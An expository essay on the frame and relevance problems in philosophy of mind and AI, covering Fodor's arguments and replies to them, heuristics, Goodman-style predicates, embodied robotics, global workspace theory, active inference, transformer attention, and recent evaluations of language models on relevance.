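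An experiment with rats suggests that some of the processes that guide action are encapsulated in much the same way as perception. C. R. Gallistel and Ken Cheng described it in another commentary on Fodor. A rat saw where some food was in a rectangular box, which had one long white wall, one long black wall, and corner panels that differed in appearance, texture and smell. After 75 seconds, the experimenters put the rat into an identical box in which they had buried the food. It dug at the right place about as often as at the place directly opposite through the centre of the box. The two places have the same geometrical relation to the walls, and only the colours, textures and smells distinguish them. In other experiments, where the food stayed in one corner, the rats learned to use the panels but still made many errors. Gallistel and Cheng concluded that a rat finds its bearings with a module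 that records only the shape of its surroundings. Fodor was pleased, since he had himself suggested spatial orientation as a possible module, but he pointed out that rats aren't people. The result weakens the claim that everything beyond perception is isotropic, but it doesn't show that human reasoning about trains or burglars is encapsulated.

### Limited reasoners

People often overlook relevant facts, and some critics thought this removed most of the problem. The economist Herbert Simon had argued since the 1950s that a theory of rationality should account for people's limited time and information. He said they "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000 instead of waiting to compare every possible buyer.

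Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson applied similar ideas to relevance. In their theory, information is more relevant the more it adds to what somebody already believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A listener trying to understand a remark therefore only needs to find an interpretation that is worth the effort, not everything that bears on the remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites both Simon and Sperber and Wilson for the view that an account of rationality can allow for limited computing resources.

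Fodor accepted that people are forgetful, inconsistent and often short-sighted, but he thought a theory of thinking should ignore these faults, as a physicist might ignore friction. He told the psychologist John Morton that "it's not hard to build a stupid machine", and he thought the difficulty was in building a clever one.

Like McDermott's defence of the sleeping dog strategy, these accounts are a reply to the demand for a guarantee that nothing relevant has been missed, but they don't specify when to stop looking for relevant facts. Satisficing works well for selling the house because the seller can easily tell whether an offer is above £300,000, but it is much harder to tell whether you have considered enough. R1 thought its plan for rescuing its battery was good enough, and it had no way of recognising that it had missed one fact, which was about the bomb.

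### Can a local process respond to the whole?

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor argued from premises 2 and 3 that classical computation could not explain central thought even in principle. His example was the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It complicates your arrangements if you intended to sail to Chicago, but not if you intended to fly, drive or walk. A computer would represent this thought with a sentence that has the same form whichever plan you add it to, but the thought's effect on the plan's simplicity varies. Fodor concluded that the effect can't depend on the sentence's form, and that a process that responds only to form therefore can't take account of it.

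Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, set out this argument line by line and found a false premise. Fodor assumed that if a thought's form fixed what it contributes to a plan, the thought would have to complicate every plan by the same amount. But the same contribution can have different effects in different contexts. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon barely changes its size, whereas adding a gram to a star on the verge of collapse could change its size enormously.

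Fodor himself had given an example of this. The sentence "John loves Mary" always adds three words to a text, which makes an odd word count even and an even one odd. He accepted that the sentence makes the same contribution each time although the result varies, but denied that simplicity works like this.

Ludwig and Schneider also considered whether Fodor could rescue the argument by assuming that a belief has its own degree of simplicity, which it adds to that of the whole. They answered with a geometrical counterexample in which a figure's complexity is its number of sides. Fitting a four-sided square into the notch of a six-sided L-shaped figure reduces the number of sides to four, but attaching the same square to the middle of one side of a rectangle increases the number from four to eight.

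A very short program can do the same for the wind. Suppose it stores each plan as a list of steps, and its only rule is to insert the step "hire a motor" if the list contains "sail" and the memory contains "no wind". The rule makes the plan to sail to Chicago longer but doesn't change the plan to drive there. The program responds only to the forms of the symbols, and "no wind" has the same form in both cases.

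Fodor discussed a looser computational theory, in which a symbol's relations to the symbols around it can also affect what it does. He thought such a system would no longer be the classical kind that Alan Turing described. Ludwig and Schneider replied that their objection doesn't need the looser theory. The gram's mass is not a relation to the star, and the results differ because that mass is combined with the masses already there. Pinker didn't mind abandoning the classical design, since he had claimed only that the mind computes, not that it has the architecture of a Turing machine.

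Fodor's argument from premise 3 therefore doesn't prove that classical computation can't track simplicity as people do. It could still be true that no classical system does so, but Ludwig and Schneider treat that as a question for experiment. They think the results will probably favour computation, because scientists have so far been able to explain properties that depend on a thing's surroundings through more basic properties of the parts and their arrangement. For example, physicists derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from laws that don't mention planets.

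The program about the wind has a different weakness. It works because somebody wrote a rule that connects wind with sailing. A person who hears that there will be no wind can also work out that the washing will dry slowly, that it is a good day to paint the fence with a sprayer, and that smoke from the neighbour's barbecue will linger. The program has no rules for these conclusions, and adding them would still leave out countless others. Ludwig and Schneider call this difficulty the relevance problem and distinguish it from the one about simplicity. They think it comes from isotropy and remains even if the argument about simplicity fails. *Yes, it does*, Schneider's reply to Fodor's book, divides Fodor's case in the same way.

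### Searching without looking at everything

Premise 4 is that a classical system could take account of everything it knows only by going through all of it. Internet search engines are a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search for "banana" and "mandolin", which finds the pages containing both words, among several billion, in a fraction of a second. The engine has already built an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs, so when the request arrives it only has to find the pages that are on both lists. If "mandolin" occurs on a million pages out of ten billion, the engine can ignore 99.99 per cent of its store without looking at it.

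The search can reach any page, so a process doesn't have to be encapsulated to be fast. The truth table with 10⁹⁰ rows is misleading for a similar reason. The satisfiability solvers behind answer set programming can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, so they settle many problems with far more than 300 basic sentences. Neither solvers nor people are guaranteed to finish quickly on every problem.

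The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that fast retrieval is possible but doubts that it addresses Fodor's real concern. A search engine can find everything about bananas and mandolins once someone has typed in the words. The mystery is how a thinker could work out that, of all things, bananas and mandolins were relevant, which the user has already done for the search engine.

In papers from 2005 and 2010, Samuels argued that a thinker needs only heuristics, quick rules that usually pick out a useful part of what it knows. Tractable thinking requires only that a thinker use a small amount of information each time, not that the rest be permanently out of reach. He compared these rules to search engine techniques and pointed out that nobody should expect them to be right every time.

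A heuristic could help Dennett's R1. Suppose R1 has the rule "before you move something, look up what is on it", and an index of facts by object. It would look up the wagon, check only a handful of facts, find the bomb, and leave the wagon where it is. The rule would also help with trays, lorries and tablecloths. In Gryz's variation with the frozen bomb, the temperature outside matters too, but the rule wouldn't lead R1 to check it because the temperature isn't on the wagon.

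Fodor answered in 2000 that a thinker with many heuristics has to decide which one suits its task. Anything it knows might bear on this decision, so the original problem comes back. If it used another heuristic to decide, it would have to choose that one too, and so on without end.

This regress begins only if the thinker deliberates about which rule to use. A driver who brakes when the car ahead's brake lights come on doesn't first decide that brake lights are relevant. Practice has connected the response with the signal, and evolution may have established other such connections. When a feature of the situation triggers a rule directly, the thinker doesn't need another rule to select it, so Fodor's argument doesn't show that a system of heuristics must get stuck.

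It is harder to explain why the triggered rules so often pick out the right things in new situations. A driver might slow down because she has just passed an ice cream van and remembers that the schools have closed early for the holidays, a combination no driving instructor taught her. She used a heuristic in the sense that she didn't search through everything she knows, but we still need to explain which heuristic would bring to mind the school holidays and not the price of ice cream.

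Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, went further and sketched a mechanism in which sentences of natural language combine the outputs of several modules. Another part of the mind generates new sentences as suppositions, and the thinker evaluates these with principles people already use to interpret speech and judge what others tell them. He argued that such a system could run in a reasonable time. If he is right, flexible thinking doesn't require a central system with unrestricted access to everything, although his proposal is an outline and not a working model.

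### What supports the conclusion

Premises 1 and 2 describe only what a good thinker can do, which would pose no difficulty if some classical machine could do it too. The conclusion therefore depends on premises 3 and 4, and neither is true in the form Fodor needs. A local process can have effects that vary with the whole, as the program about the wind does, and a search can draw on a very large store without examining every item in it.

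Fodor still has the weaker argument that people have long tried and failed to build classical systems that find what is relevant in open-ended situations. Ludwig and Schneider allow that these failures may be some evidence that future attempts will fail too. This claim is much more modest than a proof, since one successful system would refute it. It also applies only to systems that store what they know as sentence-like symbols, which neural networks do not.

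In 1983 Fodor concluded, far more pessimistically, that in understanding how people form beliefs, cognitive science was "no farther advanced than we were in the darkest days of behaviorism". Sam Glucksberg, another psychologist who commented on Fodor, objected that researchers had made reasonable progress with plainly unencapsulated systems, such as human memory. Fodor answered that they had discovered that memory is isotropic and Quinean but had no idea how it manages to be so. That was a fair description of the relevance problem in 1985, but it gives no reason to think it can't be solved.

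### Fridgeons

Fodor's 1987 essay contains a separate argument about the law of inertia, which people usually justify by observing that most things stay the same when somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions bombs as an obvious exception, but Fodor had a deeper objection. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he turns it off, none of them is. A litre of water contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so flipping the switch changes at least 10²⁶ facts about a bottle of water on the other side of the world. If we count such facts, it is no longer clear that most actions leave most things unchanged.

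Fridgeons cause no trouble in logic. We can define them with one formula:

Fridgeon(x, s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ On(Fridge, s)

The only fluent that changes is On(Fridge, s), and it needs one successor state axiom, like any other fluent. A program can determine whether a particle is a fridgeon by checking whether the fridge is on, so it never has to store or update a list of fridgeons.

But this works because the designer made On(Fridge, s) the basic fluent and defined fridgeons in terms of it. Logic doesn't justify this choice, and a different one can change what the law of inertia predicts. Return to object A from the first example of the frame problem, which somebody paints blue in the house and then carries into the garden. To keep things simple, suppose that every object is either blue or green. We can define a new fluent:

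G(x, s) ↔ (Blue(x, s) ∧ InHouse(x, s)) ∨ (Green(x, s) ∧ ¬InHouse(x, s))

An object is G if it is blue and in the house, or green and somewhere else. After the painting, A is blue and in the house, so it is G. If we apply the law of inertia to colour, A stays blue when it moves to the garden and is no longer G. If we apply it to G instead, A stays G and must therefore turn green, but the law was supposed to rule out a garden that turns everything green. If we apply the law to both fluents and minimise abnormality, we get one minimal model in which A stays blue and another in which it turns green, much as in the Yale shooting problem.

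We can define blue in terms of G, just as we defined G in terms of blue. An object is blue if it is G and in the house, or if it is not G and is somewhere else. The two definitions are equally long, so we can't show that G is an artificial fluent by pointing out that its definition mentions two colours and a place.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same symmetry in reasoning from past to future. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, "grue" applies only to green things before a certain time and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds seen afterwards. Induction gives sensible results only with suitable predicates, and Fodor showed that this is also true of the law of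 inertia.

G is easier to deal with than "grue" in one respect, because we can carry a blue object into a garden and look at it, whereas no observation before the chosen time can distinguish green from grue. A designer who has seen objects keep their colour when moved has a good reason to apply inertia to colour and not to G. In explanation closure terms, "a thing changes colour only if somebody paints it" is roughly true, while "a thing stops being G only if somebody paints it" is false, because carrying it out of the house is enough. But this reasoning relies on knowledge about paint and gardens, and we still need induction to conclude that the next garden will be like the last one. Goodman's puzzle applies to that induction.

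The fridgeon argument therefore doesn't undermine the successor state axioms or the inertia rules of answer set programming, which were never meant to choose predicates. But it does show that "most things stay the same" can't justify the law of inertia until somebody has decided which properties to count. A robot that had to form its own concepts would also need to discover which properties tend to last.

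## Proposals for how minds and learned systems find what is relevant

A robot that forms its own concepts also has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, because the same fact can matter in one situation and not in another. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program following explicit rules can't do this. His example was a program that looks for a face in a picture. Two dots are eyes only if they are part of a face. The program could recognise the face by its shape and hair, but it first has to tell these from shadows and highlights. For that it needs a broader context, such as a home, where faces are likely. To recognise the home it needs an even broader context, or it might attend to the clouds instead of the people. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

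Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traced the regress to the symbols such programs start with. A symbol for a dot means the same wherever it occurs, so the program needs a rule to work out what the dot signifies in a given context. That rule is made of the same kind of symbols, so the program needs a second rule to work out when the first applies, and so on.

In the 1970s AI researchers tried to avoid this by packaging knowledge in advance. A restaurant "script", for instance, would list ordering, eating and paying, so a program could ignore everything else. Seager points out in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that this is circular, because filling the packages requires knowing what is relevant to what, which is the knowledge the program lacked. The packages worked in small artificial worlds, where the designer could decide what was relevant, but nobody managed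 to extend them much further.

Dreyfus's example is less convincing now that phone cameras find faces without first establishing that the picture shows a home. A program can consider the eyes and the face together. Two dots make a face a little more likely, a face-shaped outline makes it more likely that the dots are eyes, and the program chooses the interpretation that fits best overall. The regress starts only if the program must be sure of the context before it can use the features. However, a face detector performs only one task, and Dreyfus was asking how people cope with contexts that nobody listed for them.

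### Robots without a model of the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that have no detailed internal description of their surroundings and instead repeatedly sense the world and react to what they find. Such a robot has no database to update after each action, so neither the logical nor the computational frame problem arises for it. Dreyfus approved of the approach but thought these robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that they respond only to fixed features of the environment and not to changes in what those features mean.

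Wheeler thought robots of this kind had solved half of the problem. One of his examples is Barbara Webb's robotic model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns towards that side. Each ear connects to the legs through a nerve cell whose activity fades at a rate matched to the song's rhythm, so a sound with the wrong rhythm doesn't make the cricket turn. She never has to classify noises and discard the irrelevant ones, because only the relevant one affects her legs.

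Wheeler argued that special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's can solve what he called the intra-context frame problem, the problem of acting appropriately within a given context. These mechanisms may contain a simple kind of map. Another robot he describes heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. During each movement it records the directions of nearby obstacles relative to itself, uses them to choose its next heading, and then discards them. It never computes an object's shape or absolute position. The robot represents an obstacle only as a direction to avoid, so it doesn't have to work out afterwards whether the obstacle matters.

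The inter-context frame problem is how to act appropriately when new contexts keep arising, without any known limit on their number. Wheeler admitted that no collection of special-purpose mechanisms seems able to solve it. For example, if a predator learns to imitate the song a cricket follows to find a mate, the cricket has no other way to tell them apart.

Wheeler suggested a kind of system in which each part continually affects many others and is affected by them, which Andy Clark had called continuous reciprocal causation. His examples were GasNets, small artificial neural networks in which cells release simulated gases that spread and alter how nearby cells respond. The same few cells can therefore form different circuits at different moments. Wheeler thought evolution or learning might tune such a system to reorganise itself for each new context.

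Wheeler conceded that the evidence was "far from decisive". The GasNets he cited controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, which involve few contexts. A more basic objection is that the proposal explains how a system can reorganise itself but not why it would do so correctly. A network whose parts all affect one another could respond to the bomb on Dennett's wagon by attending to the colour of the walls. Wheeler's explanation therefore depends mostly on his condition that selection or learning must tune the system "appropriately".

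Dreyfus objected instead that Wheeler had kept internal representations at all, because he thought any representation raises the question of when it is relevant. In his view, experience changes how situations look to skilled people, as a city looks different to somebody who knows the way around it, so they don't look up what matters. He took his mechanism from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who found that when an animal learns a new smell, its brain's activity patterns for all the other smells change too. Wheeler answered that the obstacle-avoiding robot uses representations and has no trouble with relevance, and that the brain as Freeman describes it is itself a case of continuous reciprocal causation. Their positions were therefore closer than the dispute suggests, and the same objection applies to both. Freeman's finding implies that past experience affects every new response, but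 it doesn't explain why the effect is usually helpful in a situation the animal has never met.

### Specialists that compete for attention

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) thought Dennett had misled philosophers by imagining a robot that examines implications one at a time. In Baars's global workspace theory, the brain contains many unconscious specialist processes that work in parallel, each on its own kind of information. They compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists. The specialists react to it and compete again. From outside, this looks like a single train of thought, but each step draws on the parallel work of all the specialists.

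The bomb story illustrates how this might work. The robot's plan to pull the wagon out enters the workspace. A specialist in how objects support one another reacts with "the bomb will come too" and wins the next round. A specialist in danger receives this message and reacts with "the bomb will be next to the battery", and the robot drops the plan. The specialist in colours does not react to either message, so the robot spends no time on the walls, and no central process has to sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones.

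Shanahan and Baars also questioned Fodor's claim that an unrestricted search through everything a person knows would take too long. In a suitably ordered data structure, search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so searching a billion items takes about 30 comparisons. They allowed that such a search may miss beliefs that a person holds only implicitly, as consequences of other beliefs, and set this aside as a separate issue from how people select relevant beliefs. But R1's fatal mistake was to miss a consequence of this kind. The workspace answers R1's problem better than fast search does, because its specialists derive consequences as well as retrieve facts.

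The main difficulty is explaining how a specialist wins access to the workspace. If each has a fixed strength, the danger specialist will interrupt at the wrong times, as in Gryz's variation where the cold has made the bomb harmless. If a specialist's strength depends on the situation, something has to set it correctly, which seems to require a judgement of relevance. A specialist's own information isn't enough for that judgement, because whether the temperature matters depends on what the robot is about to do with the bomb. Broadcasting helps by letting the temperature specialist react to the message about the bomb, but only if that specialist already connects cold with explosives. Global workspace theory describes how such a connection could take effect quickly, but doesn't explain where it comes from.

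Shanahan and Baars supported their case with analogical reasoning, which Fodor considered the purest example of thinking across subjects. They argued that the most successful computer models of analogy closely fit the workspace design. This is evidence that the design can work, but only for analogies.

### Emotions, needs and active inference

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions are nature's solution to the frame problem. Fear directs attention to the bomb before any reasoning begins and makes it hard to think about the colour of the walls. Seager, who develops the idea, observes that when people miss something relevant, it is seldom because the inference was difficult. He describes a worker filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour, who lit a cigarette lighter to see how full it was. The worker presumably knew that flames ignite petrol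 vapour. On de Sousa's account, he lacked the flash of fear that would have reminded him.

But an emotion needs a trigger that picks out the right situations. A trigger that isn't sensitive enough misses the vapour, but people learn to ignore one that is too sensitive. Engineers faced the same trade-off with an experimental Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Seager, they had disabled its automatic emergency braking because it so often engaged without good reason, such as when there was a plastic bag on the road.

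Some researchers look for the source of relevance in an organism's needs. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, start from the fact that a living thing has to keep itself alive. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison, so these already matter to it, and relevance doesn't have to be added afterwards. They describe such behaviour mathematically using active inference, a framework in which an agent has a model of its world and chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy.

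In one common version, expected free energy has two parts. One measures how ambiguous the agent's observations would be. The other, called risk, measures how far the outcomes it predicts differ from those it prefers:

Risk = Σ q(o) ln (q(o) / p(o))

Here q(o) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it follows a plan, p(o) is the probability that expresses its preference for o, and the sum covers all outcomes. Suppose Dennett's robot prefers an intact battery, with p = 0.99 for intact and 0.01 for destroyed. It predicts that lifting the battery off the wagon will leave it intact with probability 0.95, which gives a risk of about 0.04. It predicts that pulling the wagon out will leave it intact with probability 0.05, which gives a risk of about 4.18. If the plans are equally ambiguous, the robot will lift the battery off.

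The calculation gives the right answer because the robot's model includes the position of the bomb. Without that variable, the robot might predict an intact battery with probability 0.95 for both plans, and the formula would give it no reason to prefer either. An agent can also learn which variables to include, but it has to choose them from an unlimited number of candidates. Minimising free energy is a way of acting on a model, but the relevance problem affects how the agent gets a suitable one.

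*What active inference still can't do* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about active inference as a whole. It examines a recent account presented as solving the relevance problem with active inference, along with earlier attempts, and argues that none of them explains how agents pick out relevant information and ignore everything else, even in situations that seem entirely new to them. It also argues that no other framework in cognitive science has explained this. Because the criticism is about explanation, a robot that used active inference and coped well in new situations would not by itself refute it.

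Kiverstein and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. They note that the same mathematics can describe two swinging pendulums as if each were inferring the other's state, although nothing matters to a pendulum. They therefore reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for agents that choose actions by their expected results, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food. Critics reply that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical interaction between agent and environment, whereas a living agent regulates that interaction. Other critics argue that the mathematics leaves out the lasting effects of an organism's history. Kiverstein and colleagues think models with constantly shifting patterns of activity could meet the objection about history, but they say nobody has built them yet.

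### How a language model selects from its context

Large language models came from none of these proposals. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they select what to use with a mechanism called attention. The model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To determine how much token i should draw on an earlier token j, it compares the query of i with the key of j:

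w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and key match. The length of the lists is d, and m ranges over all the tokens that i may draw on, usually token i and the tokens before it. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the total on. Units called heads do this many times in parallel, and the process repeats through many layers.

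Suppose the model is continuing a sentence about what will happen to the bomb, and only three earlier tokens are available. If their scores before exponentiation are 4 for "wagon", 2 for "battery" and 0 for "white", their weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Training, rather than a hand-written rule, made "wagon" matter more than "white" here. It automatically adjusted the numbers that produce queries, keys and values whenever this improved the model's predictions, and attending to what an object rests on often helps predict what happens to it.

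This answers two of the older arguments. Dreyfus's regress doesn't start, because the model computes the weights directly and needs no further rule for choosing which rule to apply. After the first layers, the numbers that represent "bank" differ depending on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby, and the later layers work with these altered numbers, so no separate step has to adapt a fixed meaning to the context. Fodor's worry about time also looks different, because modern chips do much of the work in parallel. In a text of 10,000 tokens, each head compares about 50 million pairs, which a serial reasoner could not do before acting.

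Attention covers only the text in the model's input. What the model learned in training, such as that bombs destroy batteries, is stored in its parameters and can influence the answer without a search through a list. But a company's ten million documents are in neither the input nor the parameters. A person or another program has to choose which ones to give the model, and a poor choice can leave out the one that matters.

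The logical frame problem doesn't arise in its original form for a language model. McCarthy and Hayes needed frame axioms because their program had to prove its conclusions. A language model instead predicts that a blue object is still blue after somebody carries it into the garden, because in most of the text it learned from, objects keep their colour when people move them. It needs no frame axioms, but its predictions aren't proven, and it can be wrong about a fact that should have stayed the same. If a programmer asks the model to write a description of actions for a logical planner, the original problem returns, and the description needs successor state axioms or inertia rules like any other.

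### The earlier argument that networks have the problem too

Long before language models, some philosophers doubted that neural networks could escape the wider problem. *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem* (Haselager and Van Rappard, 1998) examined the hope that networks might use intrinsic representations, whose own structure makes them behave like what they represent. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, lifting the toy cup also moves the toy spoon inside it, so nobody has to deduce where the spoon went. Networks spread each piece of information over many units, which seemed a promising way to achieve the same effect, but Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that it would succeed.

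The title of Haselager and Van Rappard's paper suggests that the doubt about networks involves systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this requires thoughts made of reusable parts, like sentences. Shanahan and Baars credit Haselager and Van Rappard with the point that a network theory of mind that has to account for systematicity faces the frame problem as much as a classical theory does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard's paper and Samuels's 2010 paper for the view that the problem can also arise in networks.

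Language models have weakened the practical side of this argument. They handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" without the stored sentences that classical systems use, and they often apply a fact from one subject to another. They have done less to weaken the explanatory side, because saying that an agent uses a neural network doesn't explain how it finds what is relevant, any more than saying that it uses a brain does.

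### A test with a library and ten facts

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure how well language models deal with the frame problem. The prompt makes the model a city guide and gives it ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, mimosas are flowering in a park, and trains are delayed. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route, which it can ignore, and which way to go. The prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the train delays, which didn't affect the walk to the library, now matter.

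Oka gave this prompt to 12 models, one in two versions, five times each and without worked examples. A second prompt, about the meaning of an invented word, tested a different problem. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information, adapting to the new facts and explaining the decision clearly, for a maximum score of 60.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 | Range over five trials |
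|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 28 each time |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Seven other small models or versions | 0.0–19.0 | 0–19 |

Oka concluded that some commercial models were beginning to give substantial answers to the problem. These models are all old now, and the low scores came from very small ones, with about one to four billion parameters. The scores also partly reflect whether a model has learned to answer questions at all. For example, Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.4 in its base version and 27.8 after training to follow instructions.

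The grading is a more serious weakness. No human checked it, and ChatGPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others, though it wasn't given the models' names. Oka reports that Phi-3 and a compressed version of it gave answers with the same surface content, yet the grader gave one 28 points and the other 19. If the answers were that similar, small differences in wording can change a score by nine points, more than the gap between the two best models. Phi-3 also repeated its answer word for word in all five trials, so its perfect consistency is not evidence about its judgement.

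Even with perfect grading, the prompt would test only part of the relevance problem, because Oka has already reduced the city to ten facts and the model learns from the question that only some of them matter. R1 had neither a list of ten facts that included the bomb nor a question about which facts it could ignore.

Dennett's story would be a worse test for a language model than Oka's scenario. Philosophers have retold it for forty years, and nearly every version explains R1's mistake, so a model trained on these discussions can recall the right answer. Oka's scenario avoids this problem because it is new, although the models were certainly trained on many other puzzles about choosing a route.

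Changing one fact in the old story of the battery and the bomb would make it a more useful test. In Gryz's variations, the battery is on the floor or the bomb is frozen, so the famous answer is wrong. A tester could hide that fact in a long inventory of the room, ask the model only for a plan, and compare the result with the plan it gives when the fact is missing. A model that finds what is relevant should change its plan if the bomb is frozen, but not if the walls are repainted.

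### Irrelevant text and long texts

Irrelevant material could do harm through attention because the weights always add up to 1, so every token takes a share. In the earlier example, "wagon" had a score of 4 and received a weight of 0.87. With the same score among 1,000 other tokens that each score 0, its weight would be only 0.05. But a score of 10 would raise the weight to 0.96, and training can produce large differences in scores. People have to measure whether it has done so for a particular kind of text.

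NoLiMa, a benchmark published in 2025 by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, tests whether a language model can find a relevant sentence in a long text when the question shares almost no words with it. The sentence is hidden in text taken from books. It might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and recognise that the sentence is relevant. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of the questions correctly when the text was short, but 69.7 per cent when it was 32,000 tokens long. At that length, most of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

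This is close to the encyclopedia's question about search engines, which was how a thinker could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant in the first place. The models' scores on short texts show that they could make the connection, but they did so less reliably when the texts contained more irrelevant material.

Meghana Rajeev and colleagues, also in 2025, added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems for models trained to reason step by step. Adding the statement that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for sentences that caused errors, so an ordinary irrelevant remark would probably cause fewer. Developers have replaced the models in both experiments several times since, so neither experiment measured the models of late 2026.

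### Success without an explanation

The claim that a system usually picks out what is relevant needs different evidence from the claim that we know why it does and when it won't. Tests in many new situations can support the first claim, which is already true of language models over a wide range of tasks. That is more than anyone achieved with scripts, GasNets or lists of heuristics. Fodor's pessimism about machines would be hard to maintain if it concerned only the first claim.

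The second claim has much less support, even though an engineer can inspect every number in a model. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 51 billion attention weights. These record how much each token drew on each of the others, but they don't give us a reason we could use to predict what the model will attend to in a different text. The rule "before you move something, look up what is on it" is much cruder, but we can tell in advance that following it will reveal the bomb but not the temperature.

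A system can also succeed for reasons that people would consider irrelevant. Seager describes a 2016 experiment with a neural network that correctly classified photographs of a volcano, some foxes, bananas, an ambulance and an abaya. When the experimenters changed the pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, the network classified all five as a boletus mushroom. Its categories had matched ours on ordinary photographs but depended on something other than what people use to tell these things apart. This is the practical counterpart of Fodor's fridgeons and Goodman's "grue", since two sets of categories can fit all the examples so far and still classify new ones differently.

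A good test record is evidence of a low error rate only in situations like those tested. If a model makes no mistakes about relevance in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in such trials is below about 0.3 per cent. Even with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an agent has only a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without a mistake. The engineers of the Space Shuttle's RCS Advisor could get stronger assurance in their own domain because they had a complete list of the switches and valves and could reason about all of them. Nobody has such a list for the situations in which people use language models, so the 0.3 per cent figure applies only if those situations resemble the trials.

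## What the word "solved" covered

The logicians who claimed to have solved the frame problem usually stated the limits of their claims. Murray Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem* is subtitled *A Mathematical Investigation of the Common Sense Law of Inertia*. Its subject was therefore the default rule that things stay as they are, not how a mind finds what is relevant.

Shanahan also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, which calls the technical form of the problem "more-or-less solved" and cites his book in support. The entry's standard is whether the solutions are adequate for logic-based AI research. A formalism could meet this standard long before anyone would trust it to run a kitchen robot.

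The entry also cites a 2015 article by Lifschitz, who reached an even narrower verdict. He defined the frame problem as describing a changing domain without specifying which conditions an action leaves unchanged. He declared that one solution, Reiter's frame default, had been vindicated, but warned that its story was only a small part of the problem's history. His article is still good evidence for the encyclopedia's verdict, because one working solution is enough to solve the problem as he defined it. In *The History of the Frame Problem*, a student paper from the University of Amsterdam, Kamermans and Schmits (2004) similarly concluded that Shanahan and Thielscher had solved the problem "as it was originally formulated".

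In his February 1985 notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy agreed with Drew McDermott that formalising non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. McCarthy was clear about which problem he meant, but by October of that year Hanks and McDermott had found the Yale shooting problem, which showed that McCarthy's axioms did not yet solve the narrow problem.

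### Morgenstern's dissent

In 1996, Leora Morgenstern, a researcher at IBM, thought the frame problem was still unsolved. She did not oppose logic in AI, and had herself developed a theory of action that handled the Yale shooting problem. She later described a program for a medical insurance company that used non-monotonic techniques. In the summary of her paper *The Problem with Solutions to the Frame Problem*, she wrote that more than 25 years of massive effort had failed, and that virtually all the research was "fundamentally flawed". In the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, she also referred to the "miserable state" of research on non-monotonic reasoning and action.

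Morgenstern's paper appeared a year before Shanahan's book, so later work may have answered some of her objections. But Reiter had published his successor state axioms five years before her paper, and she still considered the problem open. Part of the disagreement comes from her definition of the frame problem as how to determine efficiently which things remain the same in a changing world. Lifschitz's definition requires only a description that leaves out the non-effects. As Thielscher pointed out, a short description can still require a long computation, so a formalism can solve the problem Lifschitz defined without solving Morgenstern's.

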